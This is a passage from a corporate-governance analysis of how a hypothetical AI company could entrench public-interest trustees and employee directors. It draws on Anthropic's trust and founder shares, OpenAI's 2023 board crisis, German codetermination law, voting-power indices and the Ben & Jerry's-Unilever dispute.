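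Vogel then asked the stockholders to dismiss two of the five. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), the Court of Chancery held that stockholders can remove a director for cause. A deliberate plan to harass the company's managers could be cause, but trying to gain control was not enough. The director must also receive specific charges and a real chance to answer them before stockholders commit their votes. Vogel had not given the two directors that chance, so he couldn't use the votes he had collected against them. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve rested on a similar failure.

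Calder's charter could list the grounds for removing any of its nine trustees: a serious criminal conviction, a hidden conflict of interest, leaking confidential information, incapacity, or missing half the meetings in a year. It should state that a vote or an opinion about safety is never a ground for removal. Management or any trustee could bring a charge, and the accused trustee would receive it in writing at least 30 days before a hearing. An outside arbitrator would decide whether the charge was true and publish the reasons.

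The other trustees would then vote on whether to remove the person. If five of the eight remaining votes were enough, a hostile commission that had filled three seats would need only two allies to start removing people, and could gain control before the second round of appointments. If removal took seven votes, those five would fall short, but the commission's three trustees could also protect one of their own. For the most serious grounds, such as a conviction, the arbitrator's finding should therefore be enough to remove a trustee.

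A company can also remove board members without accusing them of anything, by shortening terms or changing who is eligible. The owner of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's did this with a new limit on directors' years of service. Changes to these rules, or to members' pay, should therefore apply only to members appointed after the change.

### Anthropic's planned staggered board

Anthropic's directors will eventually serve staggered terms too. KSL reports that once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

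Staggered boards became popular as a defence against hostile takeovers. While the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a buyer can't win a majority, so the defence matters most if the trust's special shares disappear. The company's filing provides for that possibility. Seven directors would form groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year. A buyer who won every vote would have two or three seats after the first annual meeting and at least four after the second. The buyer would need one to two years to take control, compared with at most one year if all the directors stood annually.

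Airgas, the industrial gas supplier, had a staggered board when its rival Air Products tried to buy it. In September 2010 Air Products won the three seats up for election, and stockholders approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting four months later. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the proposal because it would have cut short other directors' three-year terms. Air Products dropped its bid in February 2011.

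Investors object that staggered boards are less accountable to them. Most major American companies have moved to annual elections this century, and KSL notes that this makes them more responsive to shareholders on matters such as executive pay and strategy. Research on whether staggered boards harm investors is divided. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) linked them to lower company values. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), by Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no such harm on average.

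The objection has some force at Anthropic because public investors will elect only three directors even after the founders leave. Staggering those seats would weaken one of the few ways investors have to respond to bad management. It would also do little for the public as long as the trust kept its four seats.

The trustees could also lose influence. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. If the three-year terms cover the trust's directors and the charter doesn't override that rule, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who ignored the company's mission.

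## Dividing seats between public-interest members and employees

Calder AI's trustees could choose excellent directors who still know little about what happens inside the company. The employees who build and test its models know the most, and outsiders learn of their findings only if someone passes them on. This is the main argument for also giving employees a share of control. But employees depend on the company for their salaries and often for most of their wealth, so they may be a weak check on it.

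### What employees know and can refuse to do

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit until November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Many employees must have known beforehand. A director elected by the staff could have told the rest of the board, or at least asked the chief executive about the release in front of them.

Without an employee director, an employee who wants to warn the board has to go around management. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that he sent directors a memo about weak security, and that the company later cited it when it fired him. OpenAI denied that raising these concerns led to his dismissal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that whistleblower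 laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated.

Employees can also make a project hard to staff by refusing to work on it. Outside directors can vote to drop a project, but they don't have this leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

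### What ties employees to management

An employee with 20,000 shares would own $1.66 million of stock at Anthropic's offering price of $83. A 10 percent fall in the price would cost that person $166,000, compared with $1,500 for the trustee who had $500,000 in an index fund. Employees with stock therefore have much the same interest in a quick product launch as investors do, and they usually have a larger share of their wealth at stake.

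A company can also use employees' stock to keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them.

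Employees depend on the company for their jobs as well as their stock. Someone on an American H-1B work visa normally has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job. Employees who lose confidence in the company also tend to leave and lose their votes, so those who stay are probably more loyal on average. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

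### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known test of employees' loyalties is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board then had six members, three of them executives: Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not work there. With three votes of six, the outsiders could not dismiss Altman alone. Sutskever joined them, and on 17 November the board announced Altman's dismissal, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

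Sutskever had also supplied much of the evidence. He testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The dismissal therefore depended on an insider's knowledge and vote, although employees had not elected Sutskever to represent them.

Other employees soon undid it. About 500 had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft when it became public on 20 November, and press reports later put the number above 700 out of about 770. Sutskever himself signed. Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, so the threat was credible and the signatories would have lost fairly little by carrying it out.

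The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after his return.

Many employees probably believed the board was wrecking a company whose mission they supported, so it would be too simple to say they chose money over safety. The board told them very little about its reasons. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, and that investors were also pressing hard for Altman's return.

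A signed letter is also a poor way to find out what people think. Colleagues could see who hadn't signed, and so could Altman if he came back. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign. A secret ballot might well have produced a smaller majority, though probably still a large one.

The employees' victory gave them no representative on the new board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined in March 2024 along with three new outside directors. An employee director could have warned the others how the staff were likely to react, and employees would still have had the power to walk out.

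### Formulas from Germany and Britain

European governments have long experience with codetermination, which gives employees seats on company boards. They have had to work out how investors and employees can share a board without deadlock.

Germany's 1951 law for coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees normally gives the supervisory board eleven members. Shareholders and employees have five seats each, and the last seat goes to a neutral member. One of the five members on each side must be an outsider. The two outsiders and the neutral member may not work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant financial interest in the company. All three would nearly qualify as public-interest members.

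The other ten members propose the neutral one by majority vote, with at least three votes from each side, and the shareholders' meeting then elects that person. If the ten can't agree, or the meeting rejects their candidate, the law sets out a procedure for breaking the deadlock:

1. Each side picks two members of a four-person mediation committee.
2. The committee sends three names to the shareholders' meeting, which must elect one of them or give its reasons for rejecting all three.
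3. The committee can challenge those reasons in a higher regional court. If the court finds them inadequate, the meeting must elect one of the three.
4. If the court accepts the reasons, the committee sends three more names, and the same rules apply.
5. If the court accepts a second rejection, or the committee proposes nobody, the shareholders' meeting chooses the neutral member itself.

The last step favours the shareholders. Their two members on the mediation committee could reject every name, which would tie the committee two votes to two and send the choice to the shareholders' meeting. The employees' side knows this, so it has more reason to compromise.

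For an AI company, the bigger difficulty is that investors and employees may agree too easily. A retired judge acceptable to both mine owners and miners probably stands somewhere between them on wages and closures. But investors and employees with valuable stock may both want to release a model early, and they could pick a neutral member who wants that too. Calder would need its nominating commission and random panel to choose the neutral member instead.

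Germany's 1976 law covers most other companies with more than 2,000 employees. Shareholders and employees each have six to ten seats, depending on the company's size, and there is no neutral member. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair gets a second vote. The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority, but if no candidate gets one, the shareholders' members choose the chair alone. Shareholders therefore win any vote on which their members stay united. If Calder's founder offered employees half the seats but kept the right to name the chair, employees would have much less power than an equal split suggests.

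In Britain, a government committee led by the historian Alan Bullock proposed the formula "2x + y" in 1977. Shareholders and employees would each have x directors, and a smaller third group would have y. The third group had to have an odd number of members, more than one but less than a third of the board, and a majority of each of the other two groups had to accept them. A board could, for example, have four shareholder directors, four employee directors and three others. The three could decide any question on which the two larger groups disagreed.

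The committee wanted unions to organise how employee directors were chosen. It also wanted a new public body, the Industrial Democracy Commission, to help when the two sides could not agree on the third group. Employers fiercely opposed the plan, the unions were divided over it, and Parliament never enacted it.

Bullock's formula is probably the best starting point for an AI company, because several outsiders can divide the reading and support each other in an argument, which a lone neutral member cannot do. But y, the number of outsiders, would have to be larger, and someone independent of both investors and employees would have to choose them.

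### What employee directors have changed

Critics of codetermination predicted that employees would use their seats to raise wages and that investors would therefore put less money into the company. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this prediction in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), using a German reform.

Until 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform that year ended this requirement for corporations with fewer than 500 employees founded on or after 10 August, while older ones had to keep their employee directors. Jäger and his colleagues compared corporations founded just before and just after that date. These should otherwise be much alike, so the comparison comes fairly close to an experiment. The researchers also looked at limited liability companies, which the reform did not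 affect, to check that any difference between the two groups didn't simply come from the year of founding.

The paper found that employee directors had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. Companies with employee directors invested as much as other companies, if anything more. An earlier version also found that they outsourced less work and showed no clear change in profitability.

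*Voice at Work* (2021), a study of Finland by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, reached similar conclusions. A 1991 law gave employees representation in companies with at least 150 staff. It did not reduce the number of employees who quit, and it improved job quality slightly at most. Interviews suggested that the representatives mainly helped information flow between staff and management and gained little power. The help with information flow is encouraging for a board that worries about hearing of problems too late.

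Giving employees half the seats may have larger effects. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that the stock market valued German companies with equal representation about 31 percent lower than those where employees had a third of the seats. The law requires equal representation only at larger companies, so other differences could explain part of the gap. E. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found in 2018 that equal representation protected skilled employees from layoffs when their industry did badly, in return for wages about 3.3 percent lower. Unskilled workers got no such protection. Employee directors can evidently serve some workers much better than others, which is a concern for AI companies that rely on low-paid contractors.

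Management can also buy employee representatives. Over about a decade, Volkswagen secretly paid nearly €2 million in bonuses to Klaus Volkert, who led its works council and sat on its supervisory board. A German court sent him to prison in 2008, and the personnel director who had approved the payments received a suspended sentence.

These studies have limited relevance to an AI company. None measured whether employee directors would delay a dangerous product or dismiss a popular chief executive. Most employees of small German companies had no stock worth several years' pay, so they could benefit from their seats mainly through wages and job security. The 1994 comparison suggests they didn't push wages up. Employees with $1.66 million in stock, by contrast, can benefit by voting for whatever raises the share price. The evidence suggests that giving employees a third of the seats is unlikely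 to ruin a company, but it gives no reason to count those seats as votes for the public.

### Power compared with seats

Suppose Calder enlarges its board from seven directors to nine. Four are public-interest directors, employees elect three, and investors, led by the founder, elect two. The public-interest directors have 44 percent of the votes, but their share of the power may be higher or lower.

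The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a way to measure this in 1954. The Shapley-Shubik index treats each group as a bloc whose members always vote together. If the blocs join in support of a proposal one at a time, the bloc that first gives it enough votes to pass is "pivotal". A bloc's power is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

Under a simple majority of five votes, no bloc on Calder's board can pass a proposal alone, but any two can. The three blocs can join in six orders, and the second to join is always pivotal. Each bloc comes second in two of the six orders, so each has one-third of the power, even though the investors have two seats and the public-interest directors have four.

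If a proposal needs six votes, employees and investors together are one vote short. The public-interest bloc is now pivotal in the four of six orders where it comes second or third. The employees are pivotal only when they come second, after the public-interest bloc, and the same is true of the investors.

The table also shows a stricter rule and a board with five public-interest directors.

| Seats (public, employee, investor) | Votes needed | Public-interest power | Employee power | Investor power |
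|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 5 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 2 | 6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If a motion needs seven votes to pass, the investor bloc's two votes can't change the outcome. The other two blocs can pass anything together, and neither can pass anything with only the investors' help.

Under a simple majority, the fifth public-interest seat adds a great deal of power, but a vacancy undoes the gain. If one of the five members resigns, the other four hold only half of the eight remaining votes. They then need another member's vote to pass anything, and their share of the power over decisions falls from all of it to two-thirds.

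The index assumes that all alliances are equally likely, which is a serious weakness here. Calder's employees and investors both own stock and may vote together far more often than either group votes with the public-interest directors. When they do, they would have five votes to four on the 4-3-2 board, and under a simple majority the public-interest directors would have no power. If proposals needed six votes, neither side could pass anything without support from the other.

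A deadlock like that helps whichever side prefers the status quo. If Calder needs six votes to release a powerful model, four public-interest directors can stop the release, but they would need two more votes if management could release the model unless six directors objected. Whether the charter requires votes to approve a release or to block it may therefore matter more than an extra seat or two.

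Directors also don't always vote in blocs. OpenAI's three executives, for example, split in 2023. If one public-interest director on the 5-2-2 board sides with management, a five-to-four win becomes a defeat. If all nine directors voted independently, each would have one-ninth of the power, and the index would add nothing to a count of seats.

### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic gives its employees votes but no board seat. Its registration statement describes Class E, a special share class for employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic states that these shares have no economic rights and vote "only on certain limited matters". A month earlier, a Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), had reported that the shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really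 control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as voting on "specified protections".

The clearest account of what employees vote on is *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a TechCrunch article. It reports that one of the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects holds a "designated" seat. When the trust chooses someone for that seat, or wants to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse, in which case the employees decide. This is presumably the additional approval that Zinner mentions for one of the trust's seats.

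The designated director has one of seven votes but much more than a seventh of the voting power. The trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval, and the founders' share controls the election of three more. If those two groups disagree, the designated director decides. When each group votes as a bloc, the designated director has a third of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, the same as each group of three.

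This seat is probably how the founders and employees could together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz reads the filing. If the committee and then the employees reject the trust's candidate, the seat may stay empty, leaving three directors on each side. A designated director may also come to side with the founders after taking office. If the trust then tries to remove that director and the employees refuse, the founders' side keeps a four-to-three majority.

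The founders would first need the nominating committee to object to the trust's choice. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the committee, but if most of its members came from the trust's side, they could let the choice through without an employee vote.

This arrangement resembles Germany's search for a neutral eleventh member, because two sides have to accept the same person and a third party settles the dispute. In Germany, the third party is a court, which decides whether there was a good reason to reject a candidate. Here it is Anthropic's employees, who work for one of the two sides and don't need a reason for their decision.

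凤凰网 compares the arrangement with OpenAI's crisis and suggests that Anthropic has made this kind of employee power official. A vote on one director is certainly better than a weekend of resignation threats. Employees could also back the trust, and the committee's objection would then fail. But the procedure can only reduce the trust's power, because even then the trust would just get the director it had already chosen.

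These accounts don't explain how Anthropic divides the votes among its employees. One vote each would favour recent hires at a fast-growing company, while votes based on seniority or stock would favour people with the most to lose from a fall in the share price. It is also unclear what majority the employees need, whether the ballot is secret, and whether senior managers take part. The veto's strength depends on what happens after a rejection. If the trust could nominate the same person again the next day, the veto would do little more than delay the appointment, but if the seat had to stay empty for a year, the trust could lose its majority for that year.

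### Voting on reserved matters or sitting on the board

Calder could copy Anthropic and let employees vote on a short list of reserved matters, or it could give them board seats. Management can flatter or bribe one employee director, as Volkswagen did with Volkert, but it can't easily do that to 2,000 people who vote in secret. A ballot also spares most employees from having to oppose the chief executive openly.

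A staff vote lets employees respond only to the question put to them, usually after the important decisions have been made. An employee director can ask the chief executive why a safety test was late and, before the board votes, tell the other directors what the staff know. The best reason to involve employees is their inside knowledge, so a board seat suits the purpose better than a staff vote.

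A director elected by employees can't freely discuss an unreleased model with them, and her duty to the whole company means she can't simply carry out their wishes. This would disappoint some employees, who might trust her less the longer she served.

A third possibility is to let employees object to a candidate and have an outsider rule on the objection, a right Dutch works councils once had. Calder could combine this with one or two employee seats. It should not give employees the final say on who fills a public-interest seat, because they would probably back a popular founder in a dispute with the trustees.

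If employees do vote on reserved matters, the best subjects are those where their interests differ from management's. For example, management could be required to get employees' approval before weakening the whistleblower protections that employees rely on.

### Running the employee election

To let employees fill seats, Calder would have to give them special shares. Each employee should get one vote, because Calder's earliest employees own far more stock than the rest. If votes were instead proportional to stock, and 100 of its 2,000 employees held 60 percent of the staff's stock, those 100 could choose every employee director.

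The method of counting matters almost as much. If employees can each vote for three candidates, a group of 1,001 who vote together can win all three seats. Under the single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates and surplus votes pass to later choices, any group of 501 who vote together is guaranteed one seat. Calder's 100 safety researchers would still need about 400 allies. They wouldn't need allies if a seat were reserved for them, but management decides who works on safety, so it could gradually change who votes for that seat.

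Calder also has to decide whether managers count as employees. Germany's 1976 law reserves one of the employees' seats for senior managers. They choose the candidates for it, but the whole workforce votes, either directly or through delegates. A seat like that would give management a lot of extra influence at an AI company, where the founder already influences other seats. To exclude managers, Calder could use the definition of a supervisor in American labour law, which includes anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or promote other employees. But many good researchers supervise two or three people, and excluding them all would shrink the pool a lot.

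A reasonable compromise would bar executives and their direct reports from standing or voting, and let other managers vote but not stand. If Calder had 150 such managers, they would make up 7.5 percent of the voters. The greater danger is that they would pressure the people who report to them. An outside firm should therefore run a secret ballot and publish only the totals.

Managers could also influence an election by hiring supporters shortly before it. If Calder grew from 2,000 employees to 3,000 in a year, a third of the voters would be people the current managers had just hired. Requiring six months' service before an employee can vote would make it harder to add supporters in time. Candidates should have at least a year's service, as the 1976 law requires.

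The hardest question is whether contractors should vote for the employee directors. Many of the people who label data or try to provoke dangerous answers from a model work for outside firms, and they may see problems that the permanent staff miss. Germany lets agency workers vote if a company uses them for more than three months. An American company's lawyers would probably object to a similar rule, because treating contractors like employees can support a claim that they are employees. In 2000, Microsoft agreed to pay $97 million to settle a case brought by long-term temporary workers it had left out of its benefits. If Calder won't give contractors a vote, it should at least let them report safety problems directly to the employee directors.

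Staff in other countries should also vote for the employee board members. German law generally excludes employees of foreign subsidiaries from these elections, and the European Court of Justice accepted this in 2017. At an AI company with research offices in several countries, the same rule could deny an entire safety team a vote because of where it works.

Calder could keep public-interest directors in the majority and give its employees two seats, much as English hospital trusts do with their governors. Employee directors will need better protection than the outsiders, because management controls their jobs as well as the information that reaches the board. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so the founder could get rid of an awkward employee director by abolishing her job. Calder's charter should therefore forbid the company to dismiss an employee director,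 cut her pay or delay her stock during her term and for two years afterwards, unless an arbitrator agrees.

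## Making the arrangement binding on founders and investors

Calder AI's charter now protects trustees from removal and employee directors from dismissal. But the founder, who holds 55 percent of the votes, may be able to change the charter. A designer therefore has to decide which document should hold each rule, who can change that document, and who can go to court if the company breaks the rule.

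### Where to write the rules

The table gives the usual position for a Delaware company.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The people who signed it | The people who signed it, and anyone else it gives rights to |
| Bylaws | A majority of stockholders, and usually the board alone | Stockholders, and directors in disputes over seats |
| Charter | The board together with a majority of votes, plus any class whose special rights would suffer | Stockholders, and directors in disputes over seats |
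| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The trustees and whoever the agreement names |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names, often a public official |

A selection rule is weakest in the bylaws, because the board can usually rewrite them at an ordinary meeting. A contract is stronger, but the parties can renegotiate it when one side needs money. In the Footprint case, the company amended its governing agreement five times before the early investors lost their director.

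A charter is harder to change. The directors have to propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so a founder with 55 percent of the votes still needs the board's support. Delaware law also lets a charter require a larger majority to change particular clauses. Removing that requirement takes the same larger majority, so a founder can't first delete it by a simple majority and then change the clauses it protected.

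Suppose Calder's charter requires 80 percent of all votes to change the rules on public-interest seats. The founder holds 55 percent and investors hold the other 45, so the founder needs about 56 percent of the investors' votes, which a few large funds could supply. Giving the trustees a special share and requiring their consent in addition to the 80 percent vote would be much safer.

The clause also has to cover mergers. Avatex planned to merge into a shell company it had created, which would have wiped out its preferred stockholders' rights. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court held that one group of these stockholders could vote on the plan as a class because the charter protected them against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Preferred stockholders whose charter lacked those words had lost an earlier case. Calder's charter should include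 those words and also require the trustees' consent to reincorporating in another state, which Delaware has allowed with only a majority vote since 2022.

Public benefit status gives less protection than people might expect. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote to drop the status, but since 2020 an ordinary charter amendment has been enough. The directors must still propose the change, so whoever elects a majority of the board can prevent it.

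### Who can go to court

Any stockholder or director of a Delaware company can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat. A stockholder does not need the minimum holding of 2 percent or $2 million that applies to lawsuits about how directors balance profit against the public interest. A civil-society group that bought one Calder share could therefore sue if the company seated a director whom the trustees had not elected.

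A trust is different because stockholders have no automatic right to enforce it. Anthropic's trust also has no beneficiaries who could complain, so enforcement falls to the company and its large, long-standing stockholders, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain. Calder's trust agreement could also give the right to enforce it to two of the institutions that choose its nominating commission, and set aside money for their legal costs, which they probably couldn't afford otherwise.

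The terms of an irrevocable trust can still change. Meta's Oversight Board receives its money through a Delaware trust described in its agreement as irrevocable, which means that Meta can't simply take the trust back. The agreement dates from October 2019, but it was fully restated in June 2025 and amended again that December, according to the title page of the conformed copy published by the Oversight Board (2025). An earlier amendment, from the Oversight Board (2023), has a place for Meta to sign its consent. That amendment also commits Meta's platforms to say that they "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual posts, which is weaker than a promise to follow them.

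### How Anthropic's trust could be changed

Anthropic's charter created Class T, the special shares that elect directors, and a trust agreement governs the people who hold them. A Delaware trust company serves as an additional trustee with narrow administrative duties, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

The company's outside lawyers set out three ways to amend the arrangement in their 2023 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance:

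1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The same routes applied to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company, so nobody could get around a strict rule in one document by amending another.

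The second route should have closed in February 2026, when the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors. Most of the argument has been about the third. The lawyers called it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees, and said the required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

The post did not give the size of that majority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because getting 95 percent of stockholders to agree is much harder than getting 60 percent, and outsiders couldn't tell what percentage Anthropic required.

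According to a later reading of the charter, in an automated fact check on Longterm Wiki, the general threshold rose to 85 percent after November 2024, and a separate part of the test required 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock. If this is right, the failsafe was quite hard to use, and whether anyone could use it depended heavily on the founders.

The company mainly answered that the trust was new and might go wrong. The lawyers described it as a "modest experiment" that had to combine commitment with flexibility. That risk justifies having an override, especially in the early years, but not keeping its terms secret. Investors deciding whether to buy shares and researchers deciding whether to work at Anthropic had as much reason to know the threshold as the trustees did.

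By October 2026 the charter no longer contained an override. loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajority votes of several other classes of stock, and concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. Someone who read only the charter would have thought the trust was almost impossible to dismantle.

### What changed with the listing

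The trust agreement became public with the October filing, as Exhibit 99.1 according to Rijo. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, according to Lichtenberg, but an amendment could change it. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the trust's share. Those provisions offer limited protection because courts rarely second-guess how directors balance that purpose against profit.

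The listing also gave the founders extra voting power. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this would be the first such power for Anthropic's leaders and was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. It comes from the single Class F share that the co-founders hold jointly. The share has no claim on profits and keeps its 50.1 percent of the general vote however much new stock Anthropic issues.

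Extra votes for founders are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41 percent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they keep. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined holdings are roughly a tenth of the company. If they all give away the 80 percent they have pledged, they will own about 2 percent of the company but still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Anthropic tells buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

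Two conditions limit the founders' share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary Class A shares. Under the 90-day rule, the share disappears if fewer than three founders remain. Four of the seven could therefore leave without ending the arrangement. The three who stayed would keep the whole 50.1 percent, and two of them could presumably decide how to use it.

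### Whether the founders' votes count towards an override

If the founders' share has half the votes and counts towards the supermajority of stockholders needed to override the trust, nobody can reach the threshold without the founders, and the founders need much less support from other stockholders to reach it. The table shows how much less.

| Share of all votes needed | Points needed besides the founders' share | Portion of the other votes |
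|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 16.6 | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9 | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9 | 70% |
| 90% | 39.9 | 80% |

The founders' own ordinary shares lower these figures slightly further. Rijo also reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock, so they could not be counted on to resist.

If the founders' share doesn't count, an override may be nearly impossible once the company is listed. Before the listing, a few dozen venture capital firms could have settled the matter by email. Suppose small investors then own 30 percent of the ordinary shares and vote only 30 percent of those, which is about the normal turnout. The unvoted shares make up 21 percent of the total, so even if every other stockholder agreed, an override would get 79 percent and fail a test of 85 percent of all shares.

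With the founders' 50.1 percent included, the same turnout could produce 89.5 percent, enough to meet the 85 percent threshold. The trust agreement's rule on which shares count therefore determines whether the founders control the failsafe or almost nobody can use it. The 85 percent figure comes from an older charter, so the current agreement may also use a different number.

The first of the three original routes deserves as much attention. If the trustees and an ordinary majority of stockholders can still amend the trust together, founders who persuade the trustees don't need any votes from the public. If only three trustees are in office, as was often true at Anthropic, the founders might need to persuade only two.

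The founders control the election of three directors, but they can't amend the charter alone. An amendment has to start with the board, where the trust's four directors can block it as long as all four seats are filled. International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (2026) notes that the trust's authority over those seats is subject to specified procedures, one of which is the employee vote on a disputed director.

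### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq excuses a "controlled company" such as Anthropic from having a majority of independent directors and from leaving nominations and executive pay to independent directors. A company qualifies if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The reasoning is that a parent company or founding family will choose the board anyway, so an independent committee would add little. Controlled companies still need an independent audit committee.

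Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of its trust, which is a little odd, since the trust exists to keep control away from people with a financial interest. The exemption benefits management by allowing Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee. Her membership matters mainly because the committee can do more than suggest names to stockholders. It can also object to the trust's choice for one of the four seats, which sends the decision to the employees. An executive therefore helps decide whether to challenge a choice made by the body that oversees executives.

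If the trust's share disappeared while the founders kept theirs, the founders' 50.1 percent might decide every board seat, and Anthropic would still qualify for the exemption as a controlled company. Nasdaq lets exempt companies follow the normal rules voluntarily, and Calder should do so. Its charter should bar executives from the nominating committee whatever the stock exchange permits.

### Ben & Jerry's after the 2000 merger

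A well-known dispute between an independent board and an owner is the one between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, the consumer goods company that bought it for $326 million in 2000. The founders and many customers feared that Unilever would drop the brand's political and social commitments, so the merger agreement kept a separate board for Ben & Jerry's. Most of its members were independent and chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

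For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board mostly kept their disagreements private. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever opposed the decision. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

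In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, which gained the permanent right to sell the ice cream there. The board sued a week later. It also accused Unilever of freezing the directors' pay to pressure them. A federal judge in New York refused to stop the sale while the case continued, because he found the predicted harm to the brand too speculative. The two sides settled that December.

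The independent board had a clear written role and used its right to sue, but the owner still completed the transaction. Courts grant urgent orders only when waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Calder's agreements should state that bypassing the trustees causes such harm. Judges don't have to accept that statement, but many give it some weight.

In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking public statements in support of Palestinians. It later complained that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

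Unilever spun off its ice cream brands that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took Unilever's place in the dispute with the board. Magnum had already said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve, citing an audit of the Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation. Mittal rejected this as an attempt to discredit her. Ben & Jerry's then announced new governance rules, including a nine-year limit on service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The board's lawsuit was still before the New York court at the end of 2025.

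The nine-year limit itself is reasonable. Many governance experts recommend something similar, and Calder's trustees get only six years. But applying it to people already in office removed the owner's main critic without anyone having to prove misconduct. Calder's rule that such changes apply only to later appointees is meant to prevent this.

### The Ben & Jerry's risk

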